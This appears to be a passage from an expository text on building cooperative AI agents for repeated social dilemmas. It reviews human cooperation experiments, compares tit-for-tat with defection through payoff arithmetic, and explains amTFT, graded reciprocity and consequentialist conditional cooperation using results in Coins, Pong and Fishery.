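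The experiments in that 2022 paper also cast doubt on what the tables measure. In them, 845 people filled in the table twice, once for human groupmates and once for computers that contributed at random and gained nothing from the project. Of these people, 76 percent cooperated conditionally with humans and 69 percent did so with computers. Only 7 percent cooperated conditionally with humans and gave the computers nothing. Many participants may have misunderstood the payoffs and thought that matching the others would earn them more. This could matter even for an agent that only needs to predict its partner, because a confused partner may change its behaviour once it understands the game.

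A public goods table covers a single decision. In a longer game, people can also cooperate because they expect better treatment later, and their strategies are harder to observe. Two grim-trigger players, for example, cooperate throughout, just as two players who always cooperate would. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, therefore asked people to specify their whole strategy. Most chose always defect, tit-for-tat or grim trigger.

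The shares depended heavily on the game. The table shows the percentages from a 2015 version of the study, for payoffs that made defection very tempting. With payoffs scaled so that mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, a player who defected against a cooperator got about 8.1, and the cooperator lost about 2.7. After each round, the game continued with a fixed probability.

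| Average length in rounds | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Suspicious tit-for-tat | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| 4 | 47 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 10 | 14 | 39 | 17 | 7 | 2 |
| 20 | 22 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The remaining people, almost half in the longest games, chose other strategies. The payoffs mattered as much as the length of the game. When the payoff for exploitation was only 3.2 and the game lasted four rounds on average, 12 percent of people always defected, instead of 47 percent.

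Dal Bó and Fréchette also tested whether statistical methods could recover these strategies from observed moves alone, and the methods worked fairly well. But if the analyst's list omits a popular strategy, the methods can assign most of its share to the most similar strategy on the list. The estimated share for tit-for-tat may therefore include partners who play something else.

Experience also changes the shares. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) had the same people play online on 20 weekdays. They played 20 ten-round games a day with anonymous, random partners, and 94 people completed the experiment. On the first day, more than 80 percent cooperated in the first round. Over the first week, players defected progressively earlier in each game, as backward induction would suggest, but this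 shift stopped around day 7.

Mao and colleagues matched each player's moves to eleven strategies. In ten, the player cooperates conditionally until a chosen round and defects from then on. In the eleventh, the player cooperates until the partner defects, then defects for the rest of the game. After the first week, 36 of the 94 players followed the eleventh strategy in at least 80 percent of their games. These "resilient cooperators" earned less than the others on every day except the first. Most of the other 58 players had learned to defect in the last few rounds.

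A one-day experiment would have counted too many conditional cooperators, because many players began that way and changed after their partners repeatedly defected near the end of games. A simulation by Mao and colleagues suggests that the share of resilient cooperators affects how long other players cooperate. With no resilient cooperators, the others eventually learned to defect from the first round. With 40 percent, the others still cooperated for about seven rounds out of ten. The shift between these outcomes came when resilient cooperators made up roughly 10 percent of players.

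### Why AI agents may differ

These human shares may be a poor prior for AI partners. Payoffs, game length and experience can change the mix a lot among people, and a different way of producing players could change it further. For instance, selfish self-play leads agents to defect in repeated games where people learn to cooperate.

A population of trained agents can behave quite differently from people. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained agents to play Coins in two ways. Agents that learned only from their own reward became pure defectors, taking coins of every colour. Agents that also received their partner's reward became pure cooperators, a type that hardly exists in the human data. They took only coins of their own colour, even when their partner was taking those coins too. Neither method produced a conditional cooperator, the most common human type, so Lerer and Peysakhovich had to add a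 rule for switching between the two policies to get one.

The 94 people in the experiment by Mao and colleagues had each formed their own habits, but 94 AI purchasing agents could all run the same model. Sampling all 94 would then tell us little more than sampling one, and a single update by the developer could change how they all behave.

### The best strategy depends on the mix

Comparing tit-for-tat with always defecting over n rounds shows how much the shares matter. The table uses the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

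| Partner | Share | Tit-for-tat earns | Always defecting earns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cooperator | c | 3n | 5n | −2n |
| Pure defector | d | n − 1 | n | −1 |
| Tit-for-tat | t | 3n | n + 4 | 2n − 4 |

Weighting each difference by its share gives tit-for-tat's expected lead:

(2n − 4)t − 2nc − d

Suppose the game has ten rounds and each type makes up a third of the population. Tit-for-tat's lead over always defecting is then 16/3 − 20/3 − 1/3, or about −1.7 points, so always defecting scores higher. With c = 0.2, d = 0.3 and t = 0.5, the lead is 8 − 4 − 0.3 = 3.7 points, so tit-for-tat scores higher.

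A longer game wouldn't help tit-for-tat in the first population. When c and t are equal, the terms containing n cancel, and always defecting scores 4t + d points more than tit-for-tat regardless of the number of rounds. In a long game, tit-for-tat scores higher than always defecting roughly when tit-for-tat players outnumber pure cooperators.

The designer may not need to know the exact share of each type of partner. With ten rounds and 30 percent defectors, tit-for-tat wins as long as pure cooperators make up less than about 30 percent of the population. Pure cooperators are far rarer than that among people, but they might not be among trained agents.

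Sorting partners into the wrong types can also distort the result. In a population like the one Mao and colleagues observed, 40 percent cooperate until their partner defects, and 60 percent do the same but always defect from round 8 onwards. If the designer counts the second group as pure defectors, tit-for-tat's expected lead over always defecting is 5.8 points. But tit-for-tat earns 23 points against each member of that group, while always defecting earns 14. The true expected lead across the whole population is therefore 11.8 points, about twice as large.

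### Maximum reward or Axelrod's properties

Neither tit-for-tat nor constant defection earns the most in these examples. Suppose an agent defects in round 1 as a test. If the partner also defects in round 1, the agent defects throughout. Otherwise it cooperates in round 2. A partner who cooperates in both rounds must be a pure cooperator, so the agent defects for the rest of the game. A partner who defects in round 2 is probably playing tit-for-tat, so the agent keeps cooperating unless the partner defects again.

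The table compares this testing agent with the other two over ten rounds. The last two columns give the expected reward in the two populations above.

| Agent | Against a pure cooperator | Against a pure defector | Against tit-for-tat | Equal thirds | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 | 23.0 | 23.7 |
| Always defects | 50 | 10 | 14 | 24.7 | 20.0 |
| Testing agent | 48 | 10 | 29 | 29.0 | 27.1 |

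The testing agent wins in both populations, mostly because it deliberately finds pure cooperators and exploits them. An agent that only maximizes expected reward should therefore do the same whenever the mix of partners makes it profitable.

As Lerer and Peysakhovich restate Axelrod's advice, a good strategy is nice (it begins by cooperating), provokable (it tries to avoid exploitation), forgiving (it tries to return to mutual cooperation) and simple to understand. Glynatsi and colleagues define "nice" more strictly, as never being the first to defect. The testing agent defects on its first move, so it isn't nice by either definition.

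The argument for expected reward is that it measures what the agent's user receives. A manufacturer that sends an agent to negotiate one contract benefits from the terms of that contract, however the agent behaved in negotiating them. If the prior is right, no strategy chosen by another standard can have a higher average reward. Unlike Axelrod's properties, expected reward also doesn't require deciding what counts as cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich define cooperation by the highest total reward, but acknowledge that this may be a poor choice when the players' positions differ, because people also care about how they divide the gains.

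Much of the argument for Axelrod's properties depends on the prior being uncertain. If the conditional partners in the second population play grim trigger instead of tit-for-tat, the testing agent earns 12 points against each of them. Its average falls from 27.1 to 18.6, the lowest of the three, and the other two averages stay the same.

Exploitation also reduces the joint total from 6 points per round to 5, and it can do harm beyond the single play because its victims may learn to defect. One participant told Mao and colleagues that he or she started out cooperating but defected earlier and earlier after others kept cheating in the final rounds. An agent that plays once avoids these consequences, but they may affect a developer who deploys thousands of copies. If two copies of the testing agent meet, both defect in round 1 and never cooperate, so each earns 10 points instead of 30.

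Simplicity helps for a different reason, which is that the threat of retaliation encourages a partner to cooperate only if the partner can tell that the agent will retaliate. A rule that the partner can recognise within a few moves therefore gives it a stronger incentive to cooperate than an obscure one.

In a population like the human one, even a selfish agent has strong reason to be nice. If 2 percent of partners are pure cooperators, exploiting them from the first move adds 20 points in one play out of fifty, or 0.4 points on average. But the agent loses 18 points every time the test provokes a grim-trigger partner. If a large share of AI partners turned out to be pure cooperators, exploitation could become the better selfish choice, and a designer who rejected it would need other reasons.

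### Three scores

When the mix of partners is unknown, a designer can score a strategy against different partners separately instead of averaging. Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced three such scores and reused them in their second paper. Let S₁(X, Y) and S₂(X, Y) be the average rewards of players 1 and 2 when player 1 uses strategy X and player 2 uses strategy Y. C stands for pure cooperation and D for pure defection.

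- SelfMatch(X) = S₁(X, X)
- Safety(X) = S₁(X, D) − S₁(D, D)
- IncentC(X) = S₂(X, C) − S₂(X, D)

SelfMatch is the reward a strategy earns when paired with another of its own kind. Safety is the reward it earns against a defector minus what another defector would earn against that partner, so a negative value means the strategy loses something by not defecting from the start. IncentC is the amount a partner gains by always cooperating with the strategy instead of always defecting.

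For a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the scores are as follows.

| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | −10 | −20 |
| Always defects | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | −1 | 16 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | −1 | 16 |
| Testing agent | 10 | 0 | −7 |

Tit-for-tat loses one point of Safety by cooperating first and does well on the other two scores. The testing agent had the highest expected reward in both populations, but it scores almost as badly as constant defection because no score includes S₁(X, C), the agent's own reward against a pure cooperator. Exploiting such a partner therefore raises none of the scores, and it lowers IncentC because the partner receives less. The three scores thus favour Axelrod's standard over maximum expected reward.

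The scores are also incomplete by Axelrod's own criteria. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger have identical scores, so the scores do not measure forgiveness. Because nobody can list every conditional cooperator, Lerer and Peysakhovich treat SelfMatch as an indication of how a strategy would do with one such partner, a copy of itself. But two copies of an agent share the same habits, so SelfMatch cannot detect a mismatch like the one between Alice and a separately trained Bob.

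IncentC covers only two ways for the partner to behave, and a clever partner may find a third, such as cooperating with tit-for-tat until the last round and then defecting. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore suggest a harder test, in which a selfish learner trains against the finished strategy to look for any way to exploit it.

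## Switching on what the partner's actions would gain it

Tit-for-tat scores well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but no agent can play it directly in Coins, where a step to the left is neither cooperation nor defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich built a substitute called approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT. The agent estimates how much more the partner gains from each move than it would have gained from the move a cooperative player would make. If the partner gains too much this way, the agent plays selfishly for a while and then cooperates again.

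### Two pairs of policies

The designer first trains the selfish policies (D) and cooperative policies (C) described earlier, running self-play once with each player's own reward and once with the sum of both rewards. Each run produces a policy for each player, because the agent must predict what a cooperative partner would do as well as choose its own actions.

The cooperative run is easier to get right because both players receive the same reward. It amounts to a single learner controlling both players, so the usual convergence guarantees of reinforcement learning apply. Two selfish learners each keep changing the problem the other faces, so they may never converge.

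### The debit

During the play, the agent compares the partner's move a with the move c that the cooperative policy would have made in the same state s. Lerer and Peysakhovich call the partner's gain from the difference a debit:

d = Q₂(s, a) − Q₂(s, c)

Q₂ is the partner's Q function when both players follow the cooperative policies after the current move. The agent adds the debits to a running total W and cooperates until W exceeds a threshold T.

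If a and c are the same, the debit is zero. Otherwise the agent estimates it by simulation:

1. It starts B copies of the game from the current state with the partner's actual move, then continues each copy for M moves with both players cooperating.
2. It starts another B copies with the cooperative move and continues them in the same way.
3. It takes the partner's average reward in the copies with the actual move and subtracts the average in the copies with the cooperative move.

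Suppose the partner in Coins is the blue player and steps onto a red coin that a cooperative player would have left alone. In the simulations, the partner averages 3.6 points if it takes the coin and 2.5 if it leaves it, so the debit is 1.1. The coin itself accounts for 1 point, and the other 0.1 arises because a new coin appears only when the board is empty, and taking the red coin empties it sooner. If the partner had taken an unusual route of the same length toward a blue coin, the two averages would have been about equal and the debit about zero.

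### The length of the punishment

Once W exceeds T, the agent plays the selfish policy for k moves. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than α times what it gained, where α is greater than 1:

V₂(s′, C, C) − V₂(s′, DₖC, DₖC) > αW

Here s′ is the state in which the punishment starts, and DₖC means playing selfishly for k moves and cooperatively afterwards. (Lerer and Peysakhovich print the two values in the opposite order in their main text, but use this order in their proof.) The agent resets W to zero, ignores what the partner does during the punishment, and cooperates again after the k moves. Tit-for-tat, by contrast, cooperates again only after the partner has cooperated.

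In the Coins example, let T and α both be 2. After one stolen coin, W is 1.1 and the agent still cooperates. A second theft of the same value raises W to 2.2, which is above T, so the agent must punish the partner until it has lost more than 4.4 points. If the partner loses an average of 0.1 points per move when both play selfishly, k is 45 moves.

As shown earlier, a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains 2 points by defecting once and loses 2 points in each round of mutual defection that follows, so two such rounds outweigh the gain. With T at 0 and α just above 1, k is therefore 2. If each round counts only δ times as much as the one before, the partner's loss is 2δ + 2δ² + … + 2δᵏ. The table shows how large δ has to be for this loss to exceed the 2-point gain.

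| Rounds of punishment | δ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (impossible) |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.54 |
| No end | 0.50 |

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the corresponding limits as 1/2 for grim trigger and 2/3 for tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat punishes for only one round, but the partner loses 3 points in that round because it has to cooperate with a defector to end the punishment. Two rounds of mutual defection can deter partners slightly less patient than those tit-for-tat can deter.

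### Why a selfish partner would cooperate

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, under certain assumptions, a selfish partner can do no better than cooperate with amTFT. The theorem concerns an ideal version of the agent that knows all values exactly and has a threshold of zero. Let d* be the largest debit that any single move can produce in any state. The theorem requires that in every state s

V₂(s, C, C) − V₂(s, D, D) > d*/δ

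In other words, the partner has to lose more from permanent selfish play than it could gain from its best single act of cheating. The gain is divided by δ because the punishment starts one move later. The partner then maximises its reward by cooperating whenever the agent cooperates and playing selfishly whenever the agent punishes, even if it knows exactly how the agent works. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the condition is 2/(1 − δ) > 2/δ, which holds if δ > 1/2.

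The theorem also rests on two assumptions about the policies:

- **Exchangeable cooperation:** the players' cooperative policies all work with one another, as before, and every pair of them also divides the total reward in the same way.
- **Dominance of the selfish policy:** while the agent plays selfishly for k moves before returning to cooperation, the partner can do no better than play selfishly for those k moves too.

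The proof relies on the standard principle that a player who can never gain by changing a single move cannot gain by changing several. The partner can treat the agent as part of the environment, with a state that includes the number of punishment moves still to come. During a punishment, the dominance assumption rules out any profitable change. During cooperation, the partner can gain at most d* from a single change. Since rewards are bounded and distant ones count for little, a long enough punishment reduces the partner's total reward almost as much as a permanent one would. Some finite k therefore makes the partner's loss larger than its gain.

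The agent needs the dominance assumption to calculate k, because it has to predict what the partner will earn during the punishment. For cases where the assumption fails, Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest training another agent against the punishing policy to find the partner's best response.

In the theorem, the partner has information about when the agent is punishing, but two copies of amTFT lack this information about each other. Suppose both play the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 0 and k = 2, and one defects by accident. The other punishes it for two rounds. The first copy counts this punishment as a new defection and starts its own two-round punishment, which triggers another. They never both cooperate again, and each averages 2 points per round instead of 3. With T = 2, the accidental defection would not have triggered any punishment.

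### The cost of a high threshold or a harsh punishment

Raising T protects innocent partners from errors in the agent's estimates. Such errors add up over a long play. If the agent overestimates the debit by 0.01 whenever a harmless partner makes an unusual move, W passes 2 after about 200 such moves. But a higher threshold also lets the partner take more without punishment. In the Coins example, a partner that knew the threshold could steal one coin and stop, gaining 1.1 points while the agent loses 2.

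A higher α makes cheating less attractive but makes false alarms more harmful to both players. If α were 4 in the Coins example, the punishment would last 89 moves instead of 45.

Neither setting solves the problem of a partner that no punishment can deter. A pure defector can exploit the agent again each time it returns to cooperation, and in an endless game this would happen infinitely many times. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after each punishment, so that the agent cooperates less and less of the time.

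*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) proposes almost the opposite. Its agents become less likely to punish a partner if earlier punishments have not reduced that partner's defections. If punishment failed in half of the earlier periods, for example, the probability of punishing falls to one half. This avoids futile punishment. But amTFT's selfish policy also protects the agent from a defector, so using it less would leave the agent more exposed.

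### Results in Coins and Pong

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT in two games. One was Coins, played on a 5-by-5 board. Whenever the board is empty, a coin of random colour has a 10 percent chance of appearing on a random square at each step.

The other game, the Pong Player's Dilemma, is a version of the Atari video game Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth and score when the other misses. When a player scores, that player gains 1 point and the other loses 2 points, so the players do best in total if nobody scores. The agents see only the pixels on the screen.

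Lerer and Peysakhovich ran the training 100 times for Coins and 18 times for Pong, with about 40,000 games in each run. In Pong, the selfish agents learned to compete for every point and the cooperative agents to hit the ball gently to each other. They then ran 1,000 games for each pairing of strategies. The table shows the three scores introduced earlier: a strategy's reward with its own kind, its loss to a defector, and the partner's benefit from cooperating with it.

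| Strategy | Coins: SelfMatch | Coins: Safety | Coins: IncentC | Pong: SelfMatch | Pong: Safety | Pong: IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative policy | 68 | −58 | −41 | −1 | −18 | −14 |
| Selfish policy | 2 | 0 | −58 | −7 | 0 | −19 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 | −7 | 0 | −18 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 | −2 | −1 | 2.5 |

In Coins, amTFT earned almost as much with another amTFT player as the cooperative policy did with another cooperator, and it lost less than a third as much as that policy against a defector. It was also the only strategy against which a partner earned more by cooperating than by defecting. Two players using the selfish policy earned close to nothing. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) points out that two players who take every coin can expect 0 points each, because for each coin a player has a one-half chance of gaining 1 point and a one-quarter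 chance of losing 2.

The Pong results follow the same pattern, but amTFT's Safety score there is less certain. Peysakhovich and Lerer later retested amTFT with the same 18 pairs of trained agents and obtained −1.6, −5.2 and 2.6. Its loss to a defector was still much smaller than the cooperative policy's, but several times larger than in the original test.

Grim trigger scored almost exactly like the selfish policy because a harmless step can set off its permanent defection. Suppose a partner's move matches the one grim trigger requires 99 percent of the time. The chance of 500 matches in a row is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent, so grim trigger will almost certainly begin permanent defection within those 500 moves, and on average after only 100. amTFT responds to the value of a move rather than the move itself, so the same harmless differences produce debits that average out to about zero.

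This tolerance matters when agents come from different training runs. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, found that separately trained amTFT agents usually cooperated with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins.

Agents can also learn to reciprocate without a fixed switching rule. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019), some agents learned to match how nicely their partner had behaved. They cooperated more than selfish learners in Coins but did not reach the near-perfect cooperation of amTFT. The study used its own version of the game, so its scores are not directly comparable with amTFT's.

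### A partner that learns

A defector trained in advance might miss a way to exploit amTFT, so Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a selfish newcomer against it in Coins, over tens of thousands of games. The newcomer learned to cooperate, unlike those trained against a purely cooperative or purely selfish player.

Both players earned more as a result. Against this learner, an owner who cared only about their own agent's reward would therefore have done better with amTFT than with a selfish agent. The experiment also suggests that amTFT has no easily found weakness in Coins, although a different learning algorithm might find one.

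Lerer and Peysakhovich could not repeat the experiment successfully in Pong. The threat of punishment works only if the learner gives enough weight to distant rewards, and their learning algorithm became unstable when they set that weight high enough.

### The cost of simulation

The simulations make amTFT slow. With 100 copies in each batch and 50 moves per copy, judging one unusual move takes 10,000 simulated moves. Shorter simulations are enough in games where an action affects only the next few moves.

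The agent can avoid simulating by learning the Q function in advance, but this is difficult because cooperative agents never take each other's coins, so they collect no experience of the moves whose value amTFT has to estimate. Lerer and Peysakhovich added a training stage in Coins in which the learner mixed cooperative, selfish and random moves while its partner kept cooperating. The resulting Q function was accurate enough to maintain cooperation, though it worked less well than simulation.

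Stastny and colleagues found that longer simulations made the debit estimates vary so much that the agent often punished innocent partners. They instead used only the difference in immediate reward between the partner's move and the cooperative one. This works when the partner steals a coin, because the reward is immediate, but it would miss a move that benefits the partner only later.

### When the agent doesn't know the partner's rewards

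To calculate a debit, the agent has to know what the partner earns. This is easy in Coins, but a purchasing agent may not know how much a later delivery date is worth to its supplier.

Even a correct debit leaves out harm that brings the partner no gain. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games for groups of agents, includes a spiteful partner for Coins that prefers the other player's coins even at its own expense. Suppose this partner is blue and takes a red coin instead of an equally close blue one. The partner gets 1 point either way, so the debit is about zero and an amTFT agent would keep cooperating, even though it loses 2 points.

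Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, developed a method that uses only the agent's own rewards. The agent learns to predict how the partner will respond to each of its possible moves. It then estimates the partner's value by swapping the two players' moves in its own Q function. The cooperative policy maximises the agent's own value plus a multiple of this estimate, and the punishing policy subtracts that multiple instead. The method requires both players to have the same possible moves and broadly similar incentives, but their payoffs can differ in size.

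To decide when to punish, the agent measures how much less the partner's move is worth to the agent than a cooperative move would be. It adds these losses to a running total that cannot fall below zero. If the total passes a limit, the agent punishes for a fixed number of moves. This agent can respond to a spiteful partner, but its fixed punishment may be too short to cancel a large gain by the partner.

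Morri and colleagues tested the method against partners that learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gave the players a combined 6 points per round and mutual defection gave them 2. Two PPO learners playing each other ended at 2, while a PPO learner paired with the switching agent reached 5.99. When the agent always cooperated, the PPO learner exploited it, earning 3.7 points to the agent's 0.7.

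Switching helped less in CleanUp-Lite, a game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river, which earns no reward. The combined reward averaged 14 for two PPO learners, 16 with the switching agent and 18 with the agent that always cooperated. These averages varied by up to 5 points between runs, so the order is uncertain. Morri and colleagues conclude that punishment may have limited value when the main difficulty is dividing up the work. As in the experiment by Lerer and Peysakhovich, the partners learned over many games, so the results do not show how well the method would work in a single game with a stranger.

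### More than one way to cooperate

The theorem's assumption of exchangeable cooperation fails when two agents have different ideas of a fair outcome. Stastny and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated game in which both players want to choose the same action but disagree about which one.

| | Partner plays B | Partner plays S |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent plays S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

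A designer who wants the highest total will train an agent to play B, for a total of 5. A designer who wants the worse-off player to get as much as possible will train an agent to play S. If these two agents meet, both earn nothing in every round. Neither treats the other's choice as defection, because a partner that plays S against B gets 0 instead of 1 and so has a debit of −1. As a result, neither agent ever punishes the other or changes its own action.

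In a modified version of Coins, the disagreement led to punishment. Both players must reach one kind of coin together, and it benefits one player more than the other. Only one player can collect a second kind, and an agent trained to limit inequality lets the disadvantaged player take some of these coins as compensation. An agent trained to maximise the total may count this as theft.

Stastny and colleagues scored each pairing from 0 (failed cooperation) to 1 (the best possible result by at least one of the two standards). Pairs that shared a standard scored 0.82 if they maximised the total and 0.95 if they limited inequality. When player 1 maximised the total and player 2 limited inequality, the score fell to 0.12. With the roles reversed, it was 0.92, probably because player 1 was then willing to allow compensation that player 2 never took.

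Stastny and colleagues also tried giving an agent a list of acceptable standards. Before punishing, the agent checks whether another standard on the list would explain the partner's behaviour, and if so it chooses again at random from the list. When player 2 accepted both standards, its score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 with a player 1 that only maximised the total. But a partner can exploit this flexibility by insisting on its preferred standard, which it will eventually get.

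### Degrees of cooperation

An amTFT agent always follows either its cooperative or its selfish policy. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, allow for degrees in between. They train a cooperative policy πᶜ and a selfish policy πᵈ, then mix their action probabilities:

πʷ = w · πᶜ + (1 − w) · πᵈ

The number w, between 0 and 1, is the degree of cooperation. For example, if the cooperative policy steps left with probability 0.9 and the selfish policy with probability 0.1, the policy with w = 0.5 steps left half the time. The degrees only rank policies, so a policy with w = 0.6 is more cooperative than one with w = 0.3, but not necessarily twice as cooperative.

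Wang and colleagues also trained a neural network to estimate the partner's degree of cooperation from a sequence of recent game states. They trained it only on examples from fully cooperative and fully selfish players, but when they tested it on mixed policies, its estimates still rose almost linearly with the true degree of cooperation.

During play, the agent sets its own w slightly above its estimate of the partner's w. If two such agents both start by defecting, estimate each other's w correctly and always add 0.1, they reach full cooperation after ten adjustments. Against a pure defector, the agent keeps its w at 0.1 and loses little, whereas amTFT returns to full cooperation after every punishment.

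Wang and colleagues tested the method in two games:

- **Apple-Pear:** each player earns 1 point for its preferred fruit and 0.5 for the other, and every step costs 0.01. A cooperative player leaves the other's preferred fruit alone.
- **Fruit Gathering:** both players collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove a player from the game for 20 frames, and a cooperative player rarely fires.

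Two copies of the agent reached full cooperation in both games, even when both started with the selfish policy. Against opponents that alternated between cooperation and defection, the agent earned more than one that always cooperated, and the players' combined reward was higher than with one that always defected. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends graded tit-for-tat to larger groups, using a graph of how much each agent cooperates with each of the others.

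Mixing policies can produce behaviour that serves no purpose. Peysakhovich and Lerer give the example of a room where cooperating means walking to the left and defecting means walking to the right. An agent that mixes the two may stay in the middle and earn nothing. The detector also learns what cooperation looks like from the designer's own policies, so it may misjudge a stranger who cooperates in an unfamiliar way. A debit based on the value of the partner's moves is less prone to this error.

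Slow adaptation is also a problem for an agent that plays only once. Wang and colleagues report that their agent needed several episodes, each a complete game, to recognise that an opponent had changed its policy. Two copies of the agent that started by defecting also took longer to reach full cooperation in Fruit Gathering than in Apple-Pear, because each kept firing its beam and so still looked like a defector to the other.

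## Switching on the agent's own results when the partner's actions are hidden

An amTFT agent can only judge moves it can see. In Fishery, each player sees only its own half of the lake, so an agent with a poor catch cannot tell whether its partner took too many fish or few fish appeared. For such games, Peysakhovich and Lerer built an agent that uses its own reward to judge its partner, a method they call consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC). The agent cooperates while its reward so far is above a threshold and plays selfishly while it is below.

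### Setting the threshold

Fish in Fishery appear on both sides of the lake. They start young, swim to the other side and mature on the way. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3. A cooperative player leaves the young fish for its partner to catch later, while a selfish player catches every fish it can reach.

If one new fish appears on each side per round and the players catch every fish they try for, the game has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

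| | Partner spares young fish | Partner catches young fish |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent spares young fish** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent catches young fish** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The threshold lies between what the agent would earn with a cooperator and what it would earn with a defector:

T = (1 − α)ρ_CC + αρ_CD

Here ρ_CC is the agent's long-run average reward when both players cooperate, and ρ_CD is its average when it cooperates and the partner defects. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. In the simplified Fishery, ρ_CC is 3 and ρ_CD is 0, so an α of 0.05 gives a threshold of 2.85 points per round.

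### Guarantees in the long run

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two results about this rule:

- If the partner always cooperates, both players' average rewards approach those of two cooperators.
- If the partner's behaviour leaves the agent with a long-run average below T, the partner's own average is at most what two defectors earn, which is less than it would get from mutual cooperation.

The first result relies on the assumption that playing selfishly some of the time against a cooperator never lowers the agent's reward. The agent's average reward therefore tends to at least ρ_CC whichever policy it uses. Since T is lower than ρ_CC, its total reward eventually rises far above the threshold. After that, bad luck is very unlikely to push the total back below it, so the agent plays selfishly only a finite number of times. The second result holds because an agent whose average reward stays below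 T eventually plays selfishly all the time. The two selfish policies form a Nash equilibrium, so the partner can then do no better than play selfishly too.

Both proofs require the game to be reward-ergodic, meaning that any fixed pair of policies leads to the same long-run average rewards however the game starts. A lake that is permanently rich in some games and poor in others would violate this. If the poor lake yielded half as much, two cooperators would average 1.5 points per round, and an agent with a threshold of 2.85 would treat a cooperating partner as a defector. Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest comparing the two players' rewards in such cases, since a poor lake halves both, but the agent then has to know what its partner earns.

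The guarantees also leave room for small-scale cheating. A partner who catches its young fish in 4 percent of rounds leaves the agent with an average of 2.88, just above the threshold of 2.85. Over 1,000 rounds, the partner gains 40 points this way and the agent loses 120. A partner can also exploit an early record of cooperation. After 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, it takes six defections in a row to bring the agent's average below the threshold.

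Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, analysed the same trade-off for a court that cannot tell deliberate offences from accidents. If the court punishes whenever a person's rate of offences exceeds the accident rate, it will punish an innocent person infinitely often. If it allows a fixed margin above the accident rate, people can offend deliberately within that margin and almost never face punishment. Rubinstein's solution is a margin that shrinks as the record grows. With accident rate r, the margin after t periods is

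√(2k · r(1 − r) · ln ln t / t)

for some k above 1. If 10 percent of periods bring an accident and k is 1.1, the court tolerates an excess of 5.5 percentage points after 100 periods but only 0.7 after 10,000. Deliberate offences then bring no lasting gain, and an innocent person faces only a finite number of punishments.

An agent can also limit what a partner gains from past good behaviour by restarting the record from time to time. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, studied an employer who sees a worker's successes and failures but not the worker's effort. The employer reviews the results at intervals, imposes a penalty phase if they are poor, and then begins a new review. A worker with excellent early results can still coast until the next review.

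After defecting, a partner may have to cooperate for many rounds without reward before a CCC agent cooperates again. Suppose the partner in the simplified Fishery defects for the first ten rounds and then cooperates for good. The agent cooperates in round 1, gets nothing, and plays selfishly from round 2, so it has 9 points after ten rounds. It then earns 4 points per round from the partner's cooperation, but it needs 17 such rounds to bring its average above 2.85, and the partner earns nothing during them. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that a partner can shorten this period by giving the agent extra reward, which they call "giving flowers to apologize".

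Two CCC agents might never make such a gesture. If both have averages below 2.85, both play selfishly and earn 1 point per round, which keeps them below the threshold permanently. If only one falls below it, that agent can recover because its selfish play quickly raises its own average, but the other agent loses 3 points per round in the meantime. The guarantee for cooperative partners covers only those who cooperate unconditionally.

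Peysakhovich and Lerer also acknowledge that CCC offers no general guarantee against an adversary who wants to destroy value. The threat of selfish play deters only a partner who cares about its own reward. CCC can detect the spiteful Coins player described earlier, because the agent's own score falls. But it can respond only by switching to the selfish policy, which Peysakhovich and Lerer train for use against another selfish player. In some games, a hostile partner could still push the agent's reward below what two defectors would each earn.

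### A threshold for one play

Long-run averages are a poor standard early in a play, when a few unlucky steps can make a cooperative partner look like a defector. Cooperative policies from different training runs also differ slightly, and the starting position can favour one player. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore calculate a separate threshold for each step:

1. The agent simulates a batch of games between two cooperators and another batch between a cooperator and a defector.
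2. At step t, it finds the total reward that marks the lowest q percent of the games between cooperators.
3. It also finds the cooperator's average total at step t in the games with a defector.
4. It multiplies the first number by 1 − α and the second by α, and adds them to get the threshold for its own total.

They simulate 32 games of each kind and advance each one by a step for every step of the real game. This takes 64 simulated steps per real step, far fewer than the 10,000 that amTFT can need to judge one unusual move. The designer can also compute all the thresholds before the game starts.

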